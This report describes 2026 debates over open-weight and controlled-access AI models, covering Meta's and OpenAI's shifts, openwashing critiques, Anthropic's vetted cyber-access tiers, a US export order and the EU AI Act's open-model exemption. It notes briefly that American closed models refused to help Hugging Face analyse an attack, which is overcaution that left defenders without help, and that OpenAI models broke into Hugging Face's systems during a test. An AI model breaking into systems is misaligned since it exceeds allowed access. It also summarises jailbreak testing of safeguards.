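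Companies can also profit when a complement, a product people use with the one they sell, is cheap. Cheaper petrol helps to sell cars, and free models help to sell the computers that run them. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, so it gains when a business runs a downloaded model instead of paying OpenAI. Cloud companies benefit too, because they rent out the machines. Google rents out machines and also charges for its closed Gemini models. It offered Gemma 4 to its cloud customers on the day of the model's release (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*), and its *Gemma 4* launch announcement describes Gemma as complementing Gemini.

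Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it needs income from its models less than OpenAI does, and it gains if rivals can't charge high prices for theirs. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, noted that Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay on AI in August 2026 never mentions advertising. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that openness also helps with recruitment, because researchers like to work on things that other people can use.

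The benefits to users are real, but these motives make them less dependable, since a company may stop releasing weights when its business changes, as Meta did.

### How Meta and OpenAI changed course

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced many proprietary ones, and argued that developers wanted to control their own models and avoid depending on one supplier. He also said that giving Llama away would not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not sell access to models, and that Meta did not want to build its products on a competitor's closed platform, as it had with Apple's phones.

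But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced as AI became more powerful. By then Meta had put its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, the reorganised company went back to releasing closed models. Its first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

Meta's closed period was short. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with a single graphics card. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence after the "janky" ones for Llama. On 15 October Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark itself, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark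 model for coding, agentic tasks*.

Meta says that this larger model can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At 16 bits per weight it would need about 1,630 GB, so this setup requires a compressed copy with at most about 10 bits per weight. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because others can modify the weights. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

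Zuckerberg's argument for openness has changed since 2024. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the August essay, describes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". On this view, the main danger is that a few institutions will control superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and wide access reduces that danger. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that in the same statement he asked the US government to relax restrictions on training data so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones.

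Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a commercial explanation. Meta first seemed to keep its models closed in order to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, then noticed that the cost of running AI had surged and that business customers wanted more control. This fits the timing better than a change of principle does, because the philosophy in the August essay would have applied just as well in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

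OpenAI moved in the same direction, but less far. It published GPT-2 in full in 2019, but afterwards offered its main models only through its own services, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture and training data. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, though he said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority.

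OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It describes gpt-oss as open-weight, which is more accurate than Meta's description of Llama as open source. OpenAI's flagship models, including GPT-5, remain closed, so customers can either download gpt-oss for free and run it themselves or pay for access to a stronger model.

### The charge of openwashing

Openwashing means calling a release open while withholding important components or rights. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tried to measure it in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024). They assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation, licence and means of access. Many systems that their makers called open source were open-weight at best. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued that developers often withheld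 information about training data to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny.

They assess how open each component of a model is, because a company could otherwise point only to the one feature on which it does well. They continue this work in the European Open Source AI Index. Its entry for Llama 4 describes the conditions on downloading the model and gives Meta credit for making it available in a standard software package. They found no datasheet describing the training data.

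In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that downloadable models don't make their users independent of big companies. They accept that open AI offers some transparency and lets people reuse and extend existing models. But to build a new model, a developer also needs enormous computing power, data, human labour and software frameworks, and a few large companies dominate most of these. Meta and Google, for instance, created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the frameworks in which most researchers build models. Widder, Whittaker and West also think that companies use the language of openness to influence policy in their own favour.

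Companies reply that weights under broad terms give most users what they need. Google says that Gemma 4 provides autonomy, control and clarity, which it calls "three essential elements of free and open-source software". People can modify the model, run it privately on their own machines and rely on a licence they already understand. The Open Source Initiative agrees that open weights are immediately valuable to anyone who doesn't want to depend on one vendor, but objects that without the data and code, the original developer's decisions "become the defaults downstream". About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so one developer's questionable decision can affect many products.

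The companies are right that people need only the weights to use and adapt a model. A clinic, for example, can run a model from its weights without sending its records to other people's servers. But weights alone don't show what a model learned from, so the companies have no good answer about the freedom to study it, the one of the four freedoms missing from Google's list. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, likewise says that Muse Glimmer has a true open source licence but isn't fully open source, because Meta published only the weights (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

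Since 2024, companies have moved closer to what critics want on licences, but very little on data. Google and Meta have both replaced their own terms with Apache 2.0 for recent models, and half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. Companies lose little by adopting a more permissive licence, while publishing training data could bring lawsuits and help their competitors. They will probably keep using "open" to mean that the weights have a permissive licence.

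The broader claim by Widder and colleagues, that openness alone doesn't spread power, is harder to assess. It is plausible, since most strong open-weight models still come from well-funded companies. But cheap open-weight models from China are putting pressure on the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, so these models do weaken the current leaders.

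### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter to American policymakers. The letter defines open-weight models as those "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This definition doesn't mention licences, training data or training code, so it is far looser than the G7's definition of Open Weights AI, which requires an open source licence. Even so, Llama 4 fits the letter's definition badly, because Meta, one of the first to sign, doesn't license that model to companies in the EU.

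The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and others can hardly trace or reverse the modified versions. But they argue against a ban. They write that defenders need models of similar ability to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that closed models can also fail or be hacked without outsiders ever detecting it.

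They had a recent example from that month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because leading American closed models had refused to process the data. This is good evidence that refusals can hamper defenders, but one incident doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall.

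The signatories make several requests of policymakers:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets and tools for training and testing models;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models";
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws and contracts.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they concede that nobody can recall a model after its release. A rule that applies only after demonstrated harm would therefore come too late for that model, although it could still prevent the next release. The signatories would have a stronger case if they had said what evidence should be enough to delay a release.

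Accounts of who signed the letter differ because the list of names kept growing while the date stayed the same. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version, with 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day. ComplexDiscovery reported that by 28 July the copy on Nvidia's servers had 77 names, still without Amazon or Anthropic. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 270 names, including Amazon but not Anthropic. The wording barely changed. Ai2, which publishes more of its models than almost any signatory, is also missing from the later list, although EleutherAI is on it.

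Many signatories would profit from what they ask for. Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services, and The Decoder adds that many backers want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret because Altman said he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models, but The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

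Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, answered on 27 July in a blog post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

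Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since cheap open-weight models compete with Claude and restrictions on chips and distillation would slow some of their developers. The testing proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models, but it would burden open-weight developers more, because they have to find faults before release, while Anthropic can still fix a hosted model after launch.

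## What is controlled access, and who decides who gets it?

Under controlled access, a gatekeeper, usually the developer, sets the terms for using a model. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models, and in 2026 they also began to choose which customers could use some of those models at full strength. For eighteen days in June 2026, however, the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models.

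### Structured access

Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford set out the idea of controlled access, which he called structured access, in *Structured Access* (2022). He points out that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A company that publishes the weights gives away both, while one that keeps them on its own servers and only answers requests lets people use the tool without copying the weights.

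Developers can't get the same result by publishing a model with a part missing. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies, releasing it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run the chatbot or found substitute code online and could use all of it.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 anticipated controlled access more in motive than in method. The company published the smaller versions first because it thought them less useful for writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and anyone who had downloaded one could retrain it. Shevlane therefore doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access. His early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its own service. The company approved users, banned some uses such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing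 social media posts, case by case.

Shevlane distinguishes controls on use from controls on modification and copying. A developer needs both, because users who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, and users who can copy it can pass it to people the developer would have refused. He compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for dangerous sequences, which would achieve little if every customer owned a DNA printer.

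### What a gatekeeper can do

If a security company wants to use Claude to test whether a flaw in its own software is dangerous, Anthropic can intervene at several points where the publisher of a downloadable model cannot.

A company that controls access to its model can vet customers before they start work, whereas people can run gpt-oss without identifying themselves to OpenAI. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes safeguards for approved security professionals. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while companies have to supply their business registration number. The contractor Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems.

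Anthropic can log what customers do with the model. It keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and its staff can review conversations that automatic monitoring has flagged. This reduces customers' privacy, although some have exemptions.

Anthropic can also filter requests as they arrive. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that, in mid-2026, the company blocked all requests for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. It blocked requests for work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability, unless it had approved the user.

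Like any provider of a hosted model, Anthropic can also patch a weak safeguard for everyone at once or revoke a customer's access. It reserves the right to restrict or end a customer's place in the programme "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Developers can limit how many requests a customer makes, which slows down anyone trying to train a copy on the model's answers.

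Users sometimes find ways around the filters, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that internal and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of one model, Fable 5. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, and relies on monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. A developer that has published its weights can't do this for copies that other people run.

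### Who gets the strongest cyber models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use.

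The company chose these organisations itself. For instance, Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if they were on an initial list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

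A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. The vetted organisations got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. When users asked Fable 5 about high-risk cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed some of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its list of chosen partners with tiers for which others can apply. These were the rules in early December 2026:

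| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for this | The same for critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
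| What they must show | Identity, a description of their security work, basic account security | Also background checks and proof of expertise, such as accreditation or credit for a discovered flaw | Also authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

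The requirement to prove expertise favours established firms, but a smaller testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Every tier covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. In an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic said it may turn away organisations that it cannot verify, that a government could compel to hand over access, or whose main business is not defensive security. It is also more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

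Since September 2025, Anthropic has denied all its services to companies that are more than 50% owned by entities in China or other countries it considers adversarial, wherever those companies are based. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* cites an executive's estimate that this could cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue.

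OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI vets researchers and organisations and gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs and study malware. OpenAI seems to have kept a separate cyber model in its next generation, because Anthropic's comparison of cyber scores lists both GPT-6 Cyber and the flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

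### What happens after a refusal

Applicants have little recourse against either company. In July 2026 Anthropic had an appeal form and said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Its rules for the new tiers replace the form with an invitation to reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. An applicant who is refused Red Team or Specialized Access may still get a lower tier, and everyone keeps access to the ordinary models. Anthropic mentions appeals in its separate guidance on identity checks, but an organisation can pass those checks and still be refused.

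A security researcher described a worse experience with OpenAI in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's community forum. The researcher had passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system kept reporting that it couldn't verify the account or that the account was ineligible. Support staff replied that they could neither override the result nor explain it, and that the programme "does not support retries or appeals". They later agreed to keep looking into the case. The researcher suspected a software bug, and a colleague on the same team had been approved. This is one person's account, but the support staff were describing a general policy.

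### The June 2026 order

Before the US government restricted any of these models, it asked companies to share them voluntarily. An executive order issued after Mythos appeared asked companies to give the government models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

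Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic argued that nobody could release new models if every company had to withdraw one over a jailbreak of this kind. The claim is self-interested but consistent with Anthropic's published position that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

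In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on safety limits for military uses of its AI, and Anthropic had sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that because the government chose only Anthropic's models and did not explain why, some people speculated that it was targeting the company. It suggests that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat in public.

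The government relaxed the order in steps. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, so officials were in effect approving Anthropic's customers. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon researchers had identified. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

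### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department has long been able to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. It has often sent these letters over sales of chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

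Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak for the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the law settles whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export.

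Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Handing over the weights probably would be a release.

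Commerce's best reply is that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with great effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of the source code. This answer seems right for ordinary users, since distillation takes questions on a scale that Anthropic could detect and limit, but it is weaker for a foreign laboratory that has already distilled a model.

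On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export control law, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises, and that a model and its answers are informational materials, which another law protects from such controls.

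Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so Legion got its model back, but the government did not concede any legal point. Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says a licence is "no longer required" to export the models, including to foreigners in the United States. That wording implies that Commerce could require one again.

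The US government also kept a role in choosing customers. Anthropic and US officials together review every application for Specialized Access, and Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into that tier.

### What controlled access costs

The June order exposed a weakness in one of Shevlane's main arguments for controlled access, that a developer can withdraw a dangerous ability after release. Anyone who can give orders to the developer can use the same power, and customers who have done nothing wrong can lose the service. Legion, an American company, was shut out by an order about foreigners because Anthropic didn't try to separate its users by nationality. An organisation running gpt-oss on its own machines would not have been affected. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to list every internal tool that depended on the suspended models, and to plan for similar suspensions of other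 companies' models.

Controlled access also gives a few companies wide discretion. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Selective access lets both companies keep hacking abilities from criminals while selling them to approved customers, but a security firm that Anthropic refuses may have to compete with one that it accepts. Anthropic's criteria are reasonable on the whole, and the October tiers made them far more public than they were in April. But its programme gives refused applicants no independent review, even though the company told the government in June that any power to block a model should rest on a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A private seller doesn't owe its customers what a government owes its citizens, but the difference matters less when only one or two sellers have the product.

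Shevlane anticipated this criticism. He replies that governments can set rules for access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and that open release spreads power less widely than people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but gains no say over how others use it. A worker would gain little from software for monitoring employees, because only the boss is in a position to use it. These are good points about power over the technology, but they don't help a customer who has lost a service. Shevlane's remedy also depends on governments behaving better than Commerce did when it sent one company a confidential letter that gave no specific reasons.

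Filters can also refuse to help the people they are meant to protect. After the July 2026 intrusion, such refusals led Hugging Face to use a Chinese open-weight model. The mistake was predictable because records of an attack are full of malicious commands, and a filter that checks only the text can mistake the victim studying them for the attacker who wrote them.

Vetting solves this problem only for those who apply in time. In July Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two working days, a quick review but still slow for a company with an intruder in its systems. Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, so a company that joins before an attack should be better off than Hugging Face was. However, Anthropic warns that its filters may still block approved users. Keeping an open-weight model in reserve is a sensible precaution, even for an organisation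 that prefers a closed one.

The number of defenders with access was also small for most of the year. Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Even so, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within weeks, and they could start fixing them before attackers had the same tool. That head start is temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this strength within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, possibly without safeguards. Controlled access is therefore easier to defend as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws than as a permanent way to decide who gets a capability.

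### What researchers get

Researchers lose the most when a model is closed, because they can't examine how it works. Shevlane proposed ways to restore some of this access. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internal calculations, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model. Governments could require a minimum level of such access, and a central platform could host models for developers too small to run their own controls.

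The 2026 programmes give a narrower kind of access. Independent researchers, bug hunters and volunteers who maintain open source software can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and a separate programme admits life scientists. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further fund of $35 million in credits for securing open source projects. All this helps people study other software with Claude but not Claude itself, because the cyber programme only loosens the filters and its members still see only the model's answers.

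Outside testers have come closer to examining the models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They found no universal jailbreak, which is more informative than Anthropic's own assurance would be, but Anthropic invited them and reported the result itself. Researchers studying a model's training data can still learn more from Olmo 3 than from any of these programmes.

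## What does EU law require of open models?

Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, developers who release a model on sufficiently open terms have fewer duties than those who keep a similar model closed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the EU's executive body interprets these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

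### Open systems and open models

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component that does its calculations. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act still applies to a system that is marketed for a high-risk purpose, falls under the banned practices in Article 5, or must meet the transparency rules in Article 50, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a machine. Someone who publishes an open-source program for sorting holiday photographs therefore has no duties under the Act, but a company that markets an open-source program for screening job applicants does.

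Developers of large models can't rely on Article 2(12), because the Act directly regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Commission normally puts a model in this category if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Developers use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout took roughly 40 times as much. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the category, regardless of how much computation its training took.

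A developer that puts a model on the EU market is its "provider" and has the legal duties that come with that role. If Ai2 uploads a model to Hugging Face, Ai2 is the provider, not Hugging Face.

### Which duties fall away

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the exemption for open models. Its effect depends on whether a model has "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model, not open enough for the exemption | Ordinary model that qualifies for it | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
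|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build the model into products | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

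The technical documentation must explain how the developer trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* describes the representative as a person or company in the EU whom regulators can contact about compliance.

EU lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They wrote that open models with public weights, architecture and usage information should count as highly transparent, and that they can help research and the European economy (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). But they kept the two duties about training content because an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or copyright compliance (European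 Commission, *Recital 104*).

The copyright policy must explain how the developer finds and respects rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. The training summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Ai2 would have to write a summary for Olmo 3 even though it publishes the training data, because the article has no exception for developers who disclose more than a summary.

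### What the licence must allow

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The usage information must at least explain what the model accepts and produces, what it can and can't do, and what other developers need to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code to qualify.

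The European Commission explains what each of these rights involves. Anyone must be able to obtain the model free of charge. A developer may check users' identities for safety reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. People who receive the model must be able to change it and pass on their versions, even under closed terms, although a licence may also require them to use the same terms as the original. A licence fails if it does any of the following:

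- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids people to distribute it;
- requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

It is less clear whether a developer may ban harmful uses. The Commission first says that the only acceptable restrictions concern attribution and the terms on which people pass the model on. Four paragraphs later, it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The later passage reads like an exception to the earlier one, but the Commission doesn't connect them, and a court might decide that a licence that bans any uses is not free and open source.

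The main obstacle to the exemption for Google's older Gemma models is the list of banned uses in their terms. A ban on building weapons would probably be acceptable, but a list that Google can extend whenever it likes may not count as "specific". BLOOM's licence has a better chance because its list of banned uses is fixed.

### When a free model counts as monetised

The exemption also excludes developers who make money from access to the model, which the Commission interprets broadly. This covers letting academics use the model free while charging companies, selling support without which the model doesn't work, and offering the model only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. The Commission also counts requiring users' personal data as charging for the model, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it.

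Developers may still sell optional services, including support and versions with extra features, as long as people can use the basic model without them. Google can therefore release Gemma 4 free and charge for cloud computing. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not meet the requirements, because companies that earn a lot by selling access to the model need a separate agreement.

A developer who charged one euro for a fully documented model under an approved licence would lose the exemption, even though the four freedoms of free software allow charging. The European Commission makes an exception only for transactions between microenterprises.

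### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

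An open licence doesn't remove any of these duties, and the developer also loses the exemption from documentation duties. According to Recital 104, transparency and an open licence don't justify excusing a developer whose model might cause serious harm. This reasoning is sound because public weights help outsiders study a dangerous model but don't make it less dangerous.

Developers must estimate training compute before a large training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that they will, which may be before training ends. The estimate can be off by up to 30% and must include all the computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the use of other models to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing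 for all 100.

The count of training compute excludes the compute used to train a larger model that the developer distils into a smaller one. Meta, for example, described the unreleased Behemoth as a teacher for Scout and Maverick, so it need not add Behemoth's training compute to theirs. A developer can therefore use far more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a private model and release a capable smaller one that stays below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but it would have to justify doing so without relying on the presumption.

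Developers of a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may argue that it is not among the most advanced. They must provide the evidence, such as test results, and all their duties still apply while the Commission decides. They can't argue that safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that it never existed. The standard rises as the best models improve, which could help developers of open models, since a model slightly above the threshold may be far behind the leaders by the time it comes out.

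Developers of open models have more trouble than developers of closed ones with duties that continue after release, because they can't monitor how others use their copies. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show compliance, addresses this by encouraging open developers to add safeguards before release, document the model clearly and warn other developers about its risks. Meta refused to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). Developers who don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

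Meta may soon have to do this. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the open-weight version of Muse Spark, which has 42 billion active parameters, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 40 trillion training tokens, roughly the number Meta used for Scout. If Meta used that many for Muse Spark, the licence does not affect Meta's duties.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

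Many companies adapt an open-weight model instead of building their own. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Few companies come near this threshold. A third of Scout's estimated training compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on a further 13 trillion tokens. A law firm that fine-tunes Scout on its contracts would use a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

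If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took to train, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For a model like Scout, this would lower the limit for a company adapting it to about a fortieth of what it would be if the training compute were known. Developers that publish their training compute therefore protect the companies that build on their models from duties they might otherwise have.

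A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, summarise the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the extra safety duties.

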